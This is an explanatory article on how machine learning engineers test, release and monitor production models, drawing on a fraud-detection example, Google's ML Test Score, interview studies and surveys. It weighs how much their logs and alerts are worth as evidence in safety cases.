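# How Machine Learning Engineers Test and Monitor Production Systems, and What Their Records Are Worth as Safety Evidence

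## Testing, monitoring and safety cases: the background

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use these models to score card payments for fraud, lenders use them to judge applicants, and software companies use them to answer questions and write code. A model is part of a production system once its outputs reach real users or drive real decisions. Machine learning (ML) engineers deploy and maintain these models, using practices and tools known as MLOps. They test data, code and models, mostly before release, and monitor the running system by collecting and checking data from it to see whether it behaves as intended.

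Engineers test and monitor machine learning systems to keep a product running. This work also leaves behind logs, metrics, alerts, incident reports and user feedback. A company or regulator may use these records to judge whether a system is safe. The records' value as safety evidence depends on what the engineers tested for and what they would have seen if the system had gone wrong.

### One model from data to deployment

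Card fraud detection is a good example because *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how a working system operates, with details from an industrial partner. The system has five layers. The payment terminal first checks the PIN, the balance and the status of the card. Simple if-then rules then block requests that look clearly fraudulent. The remaining payments go through, and the other three layers check them afterwards. Scoring rules written by experts and a trained model each estimate how risky a transaction was, and human investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards.

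The trained model depends on a data pipeline, the chain of programs that collects and prepares its inputs. A raw payment record holds little more than the merchant, the cardholder, the amount and the time. The pipeline adds further inputs, or features, such as the customer's average weekly spending and the location of recent purchases. In training, an algorithm looks for patterns that separate past frauds from past genuine payments. Frauds made up only about 0.2% of the more than 75 million transactions that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied. To balance the two classes, the researchers trained each part of their model on all the frauds in its training data and a random sample of genuine payments.

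Engineers next evaluate the model offline, on stored data that they did not use to train it. Accuracy is useless here because a model that called every payment genuine would be right 99.8% of the time. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead measure precision, the share of flagged cards that turn out to be fraudulent, on the number of cards that investigators can check in a day, about 100. If 40 of the 100 are fraudulent, the precision is 0.4. If only 50 cards in the whole stream were fraudulent that day, the highest possible precision was 0.5, and the model achieved 80% of it. The team can track precision from day to day, but it can calculate the 80% only later, after cardholders report the frauds that the system missed.

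Good offline results do not guarantee good live ones, so careful teams release a model in steps. Zinkevich, in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a Google guide for practitioners, advises a last check on held-out data just before a model leaves the training environment, because any later fault reaches users. Almeida, writing on the engineering blog of the bank Nubank, recommends a "shadow mode" in which the new model scores live requests but the calling service ignores its answers. In a canary release, the new model handles a small share of real traffic alongside the old one, and engineers raise the share as long as it works well. Teams that deploy in stages also keep the ability to roll back to an earlier version. Once the model is fully live, the team monitors it. Fraudsters change their methods and customers change their habits, so the team also retrains the model on newer data, usually once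 a day in the fraud-detection system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe.

### When the service is up and the answers are wrong

Software companies monitored their services long before they ran models on them. O'Reilly's *Monitoring distributed systems*, a chapter by Google's reliability engineers, describes monitoring as collecting numbers about a system, such as counts of requests and errors and processing times. *The Four Golden Signals* (Willison, 2018) quotes the best-known advice from the same book, which is to watch latency, traffic, errors and saturation (how close the service is to its capacity). When one of these numbers crosses a set threshold, the system sends an alert. *Monitoring distributed systems* also warns that people who receive too many alerts begin to skim or ignore them, including real ones, a problem engineers call alert fatigue.

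All four signals can look normal while a fraud detector fails. Suppose another team changes a data format, and the feature "distance from the last purchase" now arrives as zero for every payment. Every purchase then appears to happen in the same place as the one before. Because zero is a valid number, the model accepts it, returns a score in its usual 20 milliseconds and logs no error. The investigators might now find 15 fraudulent cards a day among the 100 they check, where they used to find 40. An attentive team would ask why, but it could mistake a smaller fall, from 40 to 36, for an ordinary bad week.

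A silent failure is a wrong output that causes no crash or error message. Zinkevich considers the problem more common in machine learning than in other software, because a model adjusts to damaged inputs and declines gradually. Google Play once relied on a data table that had not been updated for six months, and refreshing the table alone raised the app installation rate by 2%. In another of Zinkevich's examples, the share of cases in which a feature has a value suddenly falls from 90% to 60%. Almeida makes the same point about banking models, where broken features raise no exceptions even though the predictions are probably worthless.

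Large language models fail in this way too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, traced several weeks of worse answers from its Claude models to three infrastructure bugs. One bug sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, a share that rose to 16% in the worst hour, after a routine load-balancing change. Anthropic was already running benchmarks, spot checks and canary releases, but its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. In March 2026, another bug made the company's coding tool, Claude Code, discard its earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for more than an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the faulty change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff.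 In both cases, user reports led engineers to investigate.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes operational monitoring, which checks whether the service runs consistently across its infrastructure, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues concluded that best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI systems after release are still at an early stage.

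### Ground truth, feedback delay and drift

To tell whether an answer was wrong, engineers need the correct answer or real outcome, which they call the ground truth. Each item of ground truth is a label. In the system of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, labels come from the investigators' phone calls and from cardholders who dispute a payment. After a set number of days without a dispute, the system counts every remaining payment as genuine by default.

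That default can make the detector look better than it is. Suppose 200 of a day's 100,000 payments are fraudulent, each on a different card. The detector's alerts lead investigators to 40 of the frauds, and cardholders dispute another 100. The other 60 victims never notice, so their payments enter the records, and the next round of training, as genuine. The records then show that the detector caught 40 of 140 frauds, or 29%, when it actually caught 40 of 200, or 20%.

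Labels also come late, and the wait between an output and its ground truth is called the feedback delay. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that when a card is misused at an online shop, the cardholder has to discover the misuse and then file a dispute with the bank. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the usual delay in fraud detection at 30 to 180 days. A new scheme that gets 50 frauds a day past the detector will have succeeded 1,500 times before the first label arrives if the delay is 30 days, and 9,000 times if it is 180.

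Late labels alone do limited harm to the records. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) shows that an estimate from the labels received so far only lags behind the true value, provided that neither the delay nor the choice of labelled cases depends on the model or the outcome. The estimate becomes biased when the model's decisions determine which labels arrive. A lender never learns whether an applicant the model rejected would have repaid the loan. Fraud investigators phone only about cards the model ranks as risky, so their quick feedback provides little information about the frauds it misses. Checking a random sample of the other payments would correct this, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider it unrealistic because each call to a probably honest customer replaces a call about a likely fraud.

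While they wait for labels, teams can watch the inputs for drift, a change over time in the data a model receives or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, distinguishes three forms:

- **Covariate drift** is a change in the inputs. In July the share of payments made abroad rises from 5% to 15%. Anyone who plots the inputs can see it.
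- **Prior probability shift** is a change in how common the outcomes are, as when fraud rises from 0.2% to 0.4% of payments. It shows only partly without labels.
- **Concept drift** is a change in what the inputs mean. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 electronic devices and 1,000 gift cards a day, with 40 frauds among the devices and 5 among the gift cards. The fraudsters switch, and the numbers become 5 and 40. A model that ranks devices as risky used to have 40 of the 45 frauds among its high scores and now has 5. Sales of both goods and the total number of frauds are exactly as before, so the input charts show nothing.

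Solozobov tested how well input monitoring can substitute for labels. He injected drift into a public set of about 590,000 card transactions and withheld the labels for simulated periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators detected covariate drift, and mixed drift that included it, in every monitoring window, but this perfect detection rate applies to drift he injected himself. The indicators missed concept drift whenever the inputs stayed the same, as any method that uses only inputs must. This limit matters most in fraud, where attackers have reason to make transactions on a stolen card look legitimate.

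Input monitoring also raises alarms over harmless changes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites work by Eck and colleagues on supply chain models in live use, where every statistical test for drift was highly significant but none pointed to an operational problem. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) gives an example from payments, where a popular item on sale and a real fraud attack can both make a detector drift before any labels exist. The sale produces false alarms and the attack produces missed frauds, so they call for opposite responses.

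### The ML Test Score

In 2017 Breck, Cai and three other Google engineers turned the company's experience with such problems into a checklist. *The ML Test Score* lists 28 tests in four groups of seven. It was written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and retrain continuously, years before language models became products, but it is still a useful guide to what good practice looked like on paper.

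| Group | The seven tests |
|---|---|
| Features and data | Written expectations (a schema) for each feature; every feature helps; no feature costs too much; features obey project rules; privacy controls; new features quick to add; feature code tested |
| Model development | Model specifications reviewed and stored; offline metrics track real impact; settings tuned; effect of an outdated model known; no simpler model does better; quality sufficient on important subgroups; inclusion considered |
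| Infrastructure | Training reproducible; specifications unit tested; whole pipeline tested together; quality checked before serving; single predictions traceable step by step; canary release; rollback |
| Monitoring | Notice of changes in upstream systems; inputs match the schema; training and live features agree; model not too old; numbers stable; computing performance steady; prediction quality steady |

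A schema records simple expectations about data, for instance that an adult is between one and ten feet tall, and a program can reject data that break them. Breck and colleagues want tests for all the code that computes features, because a bug there can become almost impossible to find once it affects both training and test data. The subgroup test, one of the model tests, checks for problems that an average can hide, such as a 50% drop in accuracy for one country while overall accuracy rises by 1%. A team can learn how fast a model goes stale by serving an older version to a few users and comparing the results.

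The infrastructure tests include the canary release and a rollback that operators should practise before an emergency. One monitoring test compares training and live features to detect "training/serving skew". Often one program computes a feature from stored data for training and another computes it from live data, and the two can disagree without anyone noticing. The feedback delay complicates the test for steady prediction quality. The test is easy for a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, because the click follows within moments. For slower outcomes, Breck and colleagues suggest asking human raters to label a sample of live cases, or checking whether average predictions match known rates.

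A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the results, and a full point for a test that runs automatically and repeatedly. It adds up the points within each group, and its final score is the lowest of the four sums. A team with 6 points for data, 5 for models, 4.5 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring therefore scores 1. At that level, the rubric's guidance is to consider "the possibility of serious holes in reliability". A final score above 3 is suitable for a mission-critical system, and one above 5 is exceptional.

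Breck and colleagues then met 36 Google teams and scored their systems in structured interviews. No test was used by more than 80% of the teams, though most tests earned at least some credit at half the teams or more. Comparing training features with live ones was among the least used tests, even though skew between the two had caused production problems for many teams. Few teams tested the whole pipeline together. Canary releases were common, mostly where existing release software made them easy. One team without such software found its only attempt so painful that it vowed never to try again.

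The interviews also revealed gaps that the teams had not noticed. One team found a thousand-line file of feature code with no tests. Another realised during the interview that it could not tell whether its worldwide service was giving poor predictions in just one country. It had relied largely on its members' own use of the product. Several teams assumed that a larger service supplying their data would catch any errors in it, and several assumed that engineers of the larger system around theirs would notice any problems. Breck and colleagues grant that this gives some protection. But a small system's errors can be lost in the noise of a large one, and a service that supplies data does not check for requirements its engineers don't know about.

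These results come from one company with a strong testing culture and in-house tools, so they are probably a poor guide to the average firm. They also rest on interviews, and how engineers elsewhere describe their work is left to later studies. A more basic limit is that the rubric gives credit for having a test and running it, so a team can score well with an alert that would miss the failure that matters.

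### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, which makes it stronger than a list of completed checks. Nuclear power and aviation have long relied on safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes them for the most capable AI systems. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) defines the claim as a statement of the property that needs assurance, the evidence as the facts and assumptions that support the claim, and the argument as the link between the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* adds the scope, which is the set of conditions under which the argument holds.

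For the fraud detector, the claim might be that undetected fraud will cost the bank's customers no more than a stated sum per year. The argument could be that the model gives most frauds high scores, that investigators act on those scores, and that the team would notice a decline in performance within a week. The evidence would be offline evaluations, canary results and the investigators' past hit rates. The scope would be this bank's cards and the current mix of payments and number of investigators.

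Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case's claim be about an outcome. The case has to explain why passing the developer's tests means that the risk is low enough, and saying that the tests were the best available only describes the process. A high ML Test Score would need the same explanation. Reviewers should presume the system unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them. Critics reply that an adequate case is very hard to write or review, and that a poor one creates false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

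A traditional safety case supports the decision to put a system into service, and engineers do not expect to revise it often. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a NASA presentation, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) note the older view that an argument was invalid from the start if it needs updating after operation begins. That standard fits poorly with a model that its owners retrain every night. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) had already proposed an alternative for aviation, a dynamic safety case that engineers update from operating data while the system is in use. The quality of such a case is limited by the data that reach it. The fraud detector's case, for example, might assume that the team would notice a decline within a week. Only the team's own alerts, hit rates and incident reports could show that assumption to be false, and none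 of them would record a decline that nobody noticed. The case would then stay unchanged, and each month without a reported problem would seem to confirm it. Anyone who wants to rely on such records therefore first needs to know which failures the people running the system would notice.

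## What engineers say in interviews

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account from engineers of the failures they notice. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, they interviewed 18 ML engineers about how they prepare data, release models and deal with faults. The engineers said they approve releases, sort through alerts and hunt for bugs by hand, though the researchers had expected deployment and maintenance to need little human work. Their release procedures were often more careful than those in textbooks, but much of their monitoring was improvised.

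### Who the engineers were and how the researchers worked

The interviews took place during the 2021-22 academic year, before the release of ChatGPT, so they are partly out of date. The engineers worked on applications such as self-driving cars, advertising, banking and cloud computing. Language models had only minor uses, such as suggesting replies in a customer-support chatbot.

Every participant had to be responsible for developing, retraining, monitoring and deploying a model in production. Shankar and colleagues recruited them in six rounds. In the first, they used the professional contacts of the professors on the team, which skewed the group towards the western United States and large companies. They then advertised in online communities and looked for people at smaller firms. The final group had six engineers from companies of fewer than 100 employees, six from medium-sized companies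 and six from companies of 1,000 or more. Twelve of the 18 were still in the western United States.

Each interview was a video call of 45 to 75 minutes with open questions, such as how the engineer usually learned of a bug. The researchers analysed the transcripts with grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from the material and use early interviews to guide later ones. They attached short labels, or codes, to passages of text, merged related codes (for example "A/B testing" and "scenario testing" into "testing") and reduced these to five themes. The main themes had settled by the 16th interview, and the last interviews confirmed them. An earlier paper on the same interviews, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), contains some fuller quotations.

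From the codes the researchers drew a workflow of four stages that repeat for as long as the model is in use:

1. **Data preparation.** Scheduled programs collect, clean and transform data, and people supervise the labelling.
2. **Experimentation.** Engineers try to improve the model, more often by adding new features than by changing its design.
3. **Evaluation and deployment.** Engineers release a change to a growing share of users and evaluate it at every step.
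4. **Monitoring and response.** Engineers watch the live system, investigate alerts and repair faults.

Interviews like these help explain how things happen and why. A log can show that someone closed an alert, but only the engineer can explain the reason. Interviews are less suited to finding out how common a practice is. Ten of the 18 engineers described releasing models in stages, but each conversation followed the engineer's own stories, so the other eight may do the same without having mentioned it. Measuring how common a practice is requires asking everyone the same questions, as in *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Engineers also cannot describe a failure that nobody noticed. Shankar and colleagues did not probe their participants about risk, fairness or data governance, so the companies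 may have had safety procedures that the engineers didn't mention.

Four other studies provide a check on what the 18 engineers said. *Practices and Infrastructures for Machine Learning Systems* (Muiruri, Lwakatare and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with people at 16 Finnish organisations in spring 2021. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) examines how data scientists and software engineers work together. *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) examines what people need from monitoring tools. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on group discussions in which teams walked through real incidents. All four deal mainly with conventional models rather than language-model products, and their samples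 differ enough to affect the answers.

| Study | Participants | Whom the researchers sought | Likely effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 18 ML engineers | People already responsible for a production model | Leaves out firms where nobody has that job |
| Muiruri and colleagues | 23 people in 16 organisations | Finnish organisations with a system in operation; 21 of the 37 approached did not take part | Leaves out experimental systems |
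| Nahar and colleagues | 45 people in 28 organisations | Mostly organisations outside big tech, with systems in production or planned for it | Brings in newcomers and unfinished systems |
| Shergadwala and colleagues | 13 practitioners | People who build monitoring tools or need them; two of the three authors worked for a vendor | Favours problems that a tool could solve |
| Leest and colleagues | 37 people in seven groups | Anyone involved in monitoring at six organisations, three of them in banking or financial technology | Colleagues can correct each other, but may also hold back |

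### Releasing a model step by step

The ten engineers who described staged deployment used between one and four stages, which they named differently (test, canary, shadow, A/B). Most of these systems retrained models automatically, but an engineer decided whether a model could move to the next stage and reach more users. The engineer read the results first and often consulted product managers or other specialists.

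One engineer at a financial technology company told Shankar and colleagues how the team released a new chatbot. The team first tried it in a sandbox, a closed test environment where staff could play abusive customers and see whether the model swore back. They then gave the chatbot a very small share of real traffic and slowly raised it. When a suggested reply looked odd, someone from the product side would write to the engineers to ask about adding a rule to block it. The engineer said the slow release helped the team catch these failures early enough to fix them.

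Engineers test a new model in several stages because each stage misses some problems. In shadow mode, a team can compare the new model with the old one at no risk to users. But a shadow test cannot show whether people like a recommendation, since they never receive it. An engineer in cloud computing said that a model's behavior in the early stages is not a good sample of its later behavior. A stage with few users is also likely to miss faults that affect only a small share of users.

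Shankar and colleagues argue that textbook advice does not adequately describe how engineers evaluate models. A textbook evaluation calculates one score, such as accuracy, on one fixed set of held-out data. Ten engineers said their teams kept rebuilding their validation sets from failures in the live system. At a small language-processing company, every failed prediction went into a queue that three people reviewed once a week. Analysts then collected similar examples for the next evaluation. An engineering manager at a bank sorted the model's errors into groups and built a validation set for each group on which the model did badly. At a self-driving car company, the team had stopped relying on overall scores alone and also tested particular scenarios, such as those involving pedestrians, cyclists and roundabouts.

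Turning each failure into a permanent test improves on the textbook method of using a fixed dataset, which goes out of date and can reveal only the kinds of error its examples cover. But the test set grows only when someone recognises a failure. If a chatbot gives wrong advice that customers believe, no one adds the case, and the next version passes the same tests with the same fault.

The final test for release was usually a product metric, a number the business already cared about, such as the share of users who click or cancel. Eight engineers said their teams had agreed on one with product managers, analysts or customers before the first release. A maker of website-building software released a change to all users only if it produced a statistically significant rise in subscriptions. The manager at the bank thought this was the right approach, because good scores in an experiment may not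 benefit the company.

Unlike offline accuracy, a product metric ties the evaluation to real outcomes. But it measures what the company wants, and a change can raise subscriptions while giving a small group of users worse results. Some teams protect particular groups by other means. The cloud company had fixed rules that reserved computing resources for its most critical customers, including hospitals at the start of the Covid pandemic, and it sometimes held back a change that improved results on average.

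A manager in online advertising estimated that a new idea took more than three months to get through all the stages. About 40% to 50% of ideas reached a first launch, and the company later dropped roughly half of those for legal, privacy or other reasons, leaving about 20 to 25 of every 100. Several engineers complained about the delay, and companies have an obvious commercial reason to shorten it.

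The other studies also give evidence of testing in steps, though in less detail. Several Finnish organisations studied by Muiruri and colleagues first put a model into a staging environment to check that it loaded properly, accepted the right type of data and made sensible predictions. One practitioner interviewed by Shergadwala and colleagues described A/B tests between the current model and a challenger. Two groups studied by Leest and colleagues tracked business metrics during a release, but one participant found it hard to tell whether the model had caused a change in those metrics, because so much else was changing at the same time. Almost all the evidence that a person approves every step comes from Shankar and colleagues.

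### Setting alerts and living with them

Six of the 18 engineers worked in on-call rotations, in which one engineer is responsible for a model for a week or two. That engineer opens a ticket for each fault or complaint, then writes a report at the end of the shift on the main incidents and how the team fixed them. Four engineers also had service-level objectives, which are minimum standards such as 95% accuracy for an image classifier. The team treats a system that falls below the standard as broken.

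Nine engineers said their teams continuously checked the features going into the model and the predictions coming out. In these simple checks, programs tested whether a value lay within set bounds, whether a column had the right type and how many entries were missing. One engineer gave the example of a table that should cover 50 American states and suddenly covers 40.

Deciding when a number is bad enough to wake somebody is much harder. The cloud engineer told Shankar and colleagues that "no one knows how to set those predicate values", meaning the conditions that turn a measurement into an alert. Suppose a feature is normally missing from 2% of records. An alert set at 3% may fire on many ordinary days, but one set at 20% will miss a fault that removes the feature for one customer in ten. The right setting depends on how much the missing values harm the predictions, and the team often cannot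 know that until the labels arrive. Some companies paid staff to do little but review such settings.

Five engineers said that staff turnover made hand-written checks hard to maintain. When the engineer who chose the bounds for each feature leaves, the successor does not know why they were chosen. Ready-made monitoring services avoid this problem, but two engineers who had considered them found their statistics hard to interpret or act on.

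When a team checks every feature and every prediction, some alerts will fire by chance even if the model works well. An engineer on a large company's recommender system said that the team ignored most alerts and that 90% of them "aren't immediate". In years of work, only one had been serious enough to get people out of bed. The 90% is one engineer's estimate, and it may include alerts about real changes that could wait. The engineer also said that the team only had to acknowledge alerts, so a record of an acknowledged alert is weak evidence that somebody investigated it.

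Shankar and colleagues also heard from experienced engineers who preferred to see all the alerts and filter them themselves, rather than silence them or have the system report less often. Even false alarms are informative to someone who knows a system's usual pattern of alerts. If three alerts fire every Monday after a data update, an engineer may learn to ignore them and still notice when a fourth appears or when the usual three do not. The advertising manager's team therefore paired newcomers, who tended to panic in their first rotations, with a colleague until they had learned the patterns.

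The defence is plausible, and it explains why an engineer might reasonably keep alerts that seem useless. It also means that monitoring quality depends on who is on duty. No study here measured how often experienced engineers pick out the alert that matters. The advertising company was trying to automate some of this judgment with a model that ranked alerts by how often engineers had acted on them. In the manager's example, engineers had ignored one alert 45% of the roughly 1,000 times it fired. Such a tool saves effort, but it may learn to hide types of alert that engineers have wrongly ignored in the past.

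An engineer in finance told Shankar and colleagues that the reason for collecting metrics was sometimes "to cover my ass". If managers asked why performance had dropped, the engineer could point to a shift in user behaviour, but the metrics did not help prevent the drop. No other engineer in the study put it this way, but the remark is a warning that a company can keep thorough monitoring records mainly to explain its failures afterwards.

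Complaints about false alarms are among the best supported in these studies. Shergadwala and colleagues heard from a practitioner who would be angry to be woken at midnight for drift that turned out not to exist. Another asked how a tool could tell unusual drift from the ordinary weekend rise in an app's use. Some interest in better alerts was to be expected, because these interviews were about what an ideal tool would do and a vendor's employees took part in the research. But Leest and colleagues heard much the same three years later without asking about an ideal tool. Participants in five of their seven groups struggled to tell technical failures from harmless shifts, and two groups complained specifically of false positives. One team had partly solved the problem by reacting only when several signals moved together, such as when a feature had more missing values and the predictions shifted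 at the same time.

Tools have improved since 2021, and companies can now buy products that track features, predictions and data pipelines. Leest and colleagues argue that each product still covers only part of the system, so engineers have to connect the signals themselves. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a wider review of 94 academic and industry sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) similarly found that software now does much of the observing and detecting, while people still do much of the configuring, investigating and responding. Only nine of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool evaluated it in live production, so engineers have little published evidence about which thresholds work.

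In the Finnish interviews, some organisations could not save their models' inputs because of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, so they had difficulty detecting drift. Muiruri and colleagues found that organisations most commonly monitored infrastructure: processors, memory, networks and response times. All of these can look normal while the model's answers are wrong, as in the earlier example of the fraud detector.

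### Retraining by feel, late labels and rules that stay

None of the engineers reported a scientific procedure for deciding how often to retrain a model. The intervals ranged from an hour to several months, and one engineer described the choice as "finger to the wind". On the recommender system, training took three to four hours, so the team started the next run when the last one finished. A cybersecurity company retrained every day because a single daily job was easier to manage than a separate schedule, and because no model would be out of date for long. Eight of Nahar and colleagues' participants also said that their teams retrained on intuition or after looking at the results.

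Google's *ML Test Score* recommends that teams measure how fast a model goes stale. The engineers skip this step because frequent retraining seems to make the rate unimportant. Seven of the 18 told Shankar and colleagues that slow, natural drift did not worry them much, since each new model learned from recent data. This is a fair argument where training is cheap and the new data are sound. But a team that Leest and colleagues interviewed had seen retraining make performance worse. The model had adapted to a temporary event that affected its training data, and performance fell when the event ended. The practitioners in the study by Shergadwala and colleagues wanted people, not monitoring tools, to decide whether to retrain, and one of them considered it too risky to replace a model without monitoring the new one.

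Retraining also needs fresh labels, and six engineers said theirs came late. The engineer in finance waited at least two weeks for feedback and sometimes never got it. As a result, the engineer had "no idea" how well the models performed on live data, considered this the biggest problem in monitoring, and could not understand why the tools did not address it.

Some teams pay people to label live data so that they can measure quality sooner. One company took two to three years to build a process for labeling live data by hand. Another hired freelancers to label about 20 cases a day. A sample of that size can reveal a large fall in quality within a week or two, but an error that affects one output in a thousand would turn up only about once every 50 days. A Finnish company that transcribes medical speech found a cheaper measure of quality, the number of corrections its transcripts needed.

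When acting on a model's predictions hides what would have happened otherwise, faster labelling does not help. The team has to refrain from acting on some predictions to see the outcome. Leest and colleagues found two teams that did this, letting the model make predictions for a small part of the traffic without acting on them. Two other teams knew of the problem but could not withhold interventions because of regulation or the risk of losses. The teams with the most at stake may therefore have the least direct evidence of whether their models are right.

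Engineers made many repairs by adding rules around the model. At the small language-processing company, a model often failed to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which has many English spellings. A proper repair would have required relabelling the training data, so the engineer instead added a rule that matched similar spellings. The financial technology company's chatbot tended to invent opening hours, so engineers there blocked every suggested reply that contained a time. Both rules were quick to add and had effects that were easy to predict, and the services kept running.

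The rules then accumulate. The engineer on the recommender system said the team kept old filters even after the model had improved, because removing one might cause failures somewhere else. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting tangle of models, rules and data transformations a "pipeline jungle", an older term, and most of the systems their participants discussed had become one. The newer study reports the same finding. A participant at a bank estimated that the bank had about 100 times as many rules as models, and a team at a financial technology company described rules before, between and after its models.

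Rules can be more than a stopgap. Two of the Finnish organisations preferred explainable rules to a more accurate model that they could not explain, partly because of regulation. But having many rules changes what a test result means. An offline evaluation of the chatbot's language model does not test the filter on opening hours, and a low number of complaints about the chatbot provides little evidence about the model behind the filter. Anyone who relies on such evidence has to know which parts of the system it covers.

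### How bugs come to light

A manager at the self-driving car company said an engineer had accidentally swapped two variables in a large change that added altered copies of the training data. Accuracy in training was high, so nothing looked wrong, but a colleague found the mistake by reading the code. It would have reduced accuracy only slightly in production, and the manager could think of no other way the company would have discovered it.

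The same manager was one of four participants in Shankar and colleagues' study who did not find code review very useful. One of the others said that reviewers might catch minor errors but that review was not worth the effort. Another accepted that bugs would reach production, as long as they were not catastrophic. The cloud engineer had once heard many complaints that people who build models ignore good software practice, and had come to think that such practice was "contradictory to the agility of analysis and exploration". Most experiments fail, so reviewing each one carefully would waste a lot of time.

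These views are more compatible than they seem, because a check that usually finds nothing can still be the only one capable of finding a particular fault. An engineer who judges code review by an average week will think it a poor use of time, but a safety assessor has to consider the rare week when only review would have caught the fault. Since these interviews, automated reviewers have come to often read code alongside people, but this doesn't guarantee that faults are caught. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 passed both human and automated review.

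The swapped variables are a single anecdote, but other teams also found silent failures late or by luck. One team that Leest and colleagues interviewed took a few months to notice that one of its filters was discarding a quarter of its data. In five of the seven groups, much of the knowledge of what a correct output looks like existed only in people's heads. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said, and others learned of problems through an angry phone call. Four of the people Nahar and colleagues interviewed relied on the product team to tell them when something was wrong. One organisation in that study built a health product for a government client and received feedback only when things went wrong.

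Colleagues and customers can catch errors that no automatic check would recognise, because they know what the answer should have been. They are much less likely to catch a wrong answer that looks reasonable. Even when they notice an error, they may not report it, or may tell someone who does not pass it on.

Even a reported bug may wait a long time. Ten of the engineers in the study by Shankar and colleagues worked from a central queue, which often held more bugs than the team could deal with promptly. The cybersecurity engineer investigated a problem only when the model made systematic mistakes for a large number of customers. This priority is reasonable for a business, but a rare, severe error would be near the bottom of the queue unless someone recognised its severity and moved it up.

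### Teams that do not watch at all

Shankar and colleagues describe careful releases, but most of the 28 organisations that Nahar and colleagues studied did no monitoring or online testing. Only 11 collected any telemetry, meaning data sent back from the running product. Nine participants, from eight organisations, said that their model teams had no systematic way to evaluate a model and made occasional "ad-hoc inspections" instead.

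Participants who did not test online said that it was difficult, that they had no standard process for it, or that they had not thought of it. Often nobody was responsible for it. Some data scientists believed that their responsibility ended when they delivered a model with good accuracy. In several organisations, the product team, which put the model into the finished software, did not plan to test the whole system either. A few companies gave the task to an existing testing department that had never handled machine learning. Breck and colleagues had found a milder form of this problem at Google, where teams assumed that engineers of a neighbouring system would notice their errors.

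Much of the conflict comes from whom the researchers chose to interview. Shankar and colleagues accepted only people who were responsible for monitoring a production model, which almost certainly excluded companies with no monitoring. Nahar and colleagues deliberately looked outside big technology companies and included systems that had not yet gone live. Their figure may also be somewhat too low, because in several organisations they could speak to only one person, and the product or operations team that owned any telemetry did not always share it with the people who built the model.

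Company size probably matters too. Five of the six engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed at large companies described staged deployment, compared with five of the twelve at smaller ones. Nahar and colleagues also found telemetry best established in big technology companies. These numbers are too small to prove much, and a large staff clearly does not guarantee mature monitoring. Leest and colleagues rated four of their seven groups at an early stage of monitoring, with mostly manual work and basic measurements that the teams rarely acted on. Three of those four groups worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees, two of them at the same bank.

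## What questionnaire surveys count

The interview studies recruited such different people that they don't establish how common monitoring is, but questionnaire surveys provide estimates. In one survey, 77% of practitioners said that they monitor their production systems. In another, a third of practitioners estimated that models were monitored in fewer than 20% of deployed projects. Both results may be right, because the 77% is a share of practitioners, not of projects.

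### Who says they monitor

The 77% comes from the 91 practitioners in *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. The researchers, at two Australian universities, got 63 responses by advertising on LinkedIn and X and messaging people on LinkedIn who had worked with machine learning systems. To make the group more varied, they then recruited 30 people at £6 an hour through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. They asked these 30 people four extra questions to check that they were paying attention and had relevant experience, and dropped two poor responses.

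More than three quarters of the participants lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States. Two thirds worked in teams of ten people or fewer, and just over half had at most three years' experience with machine learning systems. Only 24% were ML engineers. The rest included software developers, project managers and data scientists, some of whom may know that a system has monitoring without knowing what it checks.

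The 77% consists of the 47% of all participants who used automated monitoring (about 43 people), the 19% who monitored manually (about 17), the 9% who relied on user feedback (about 8) and the 2% who used a hybrid of these (about 2). Experienced participants were no more likely than beginners to use automated methods.

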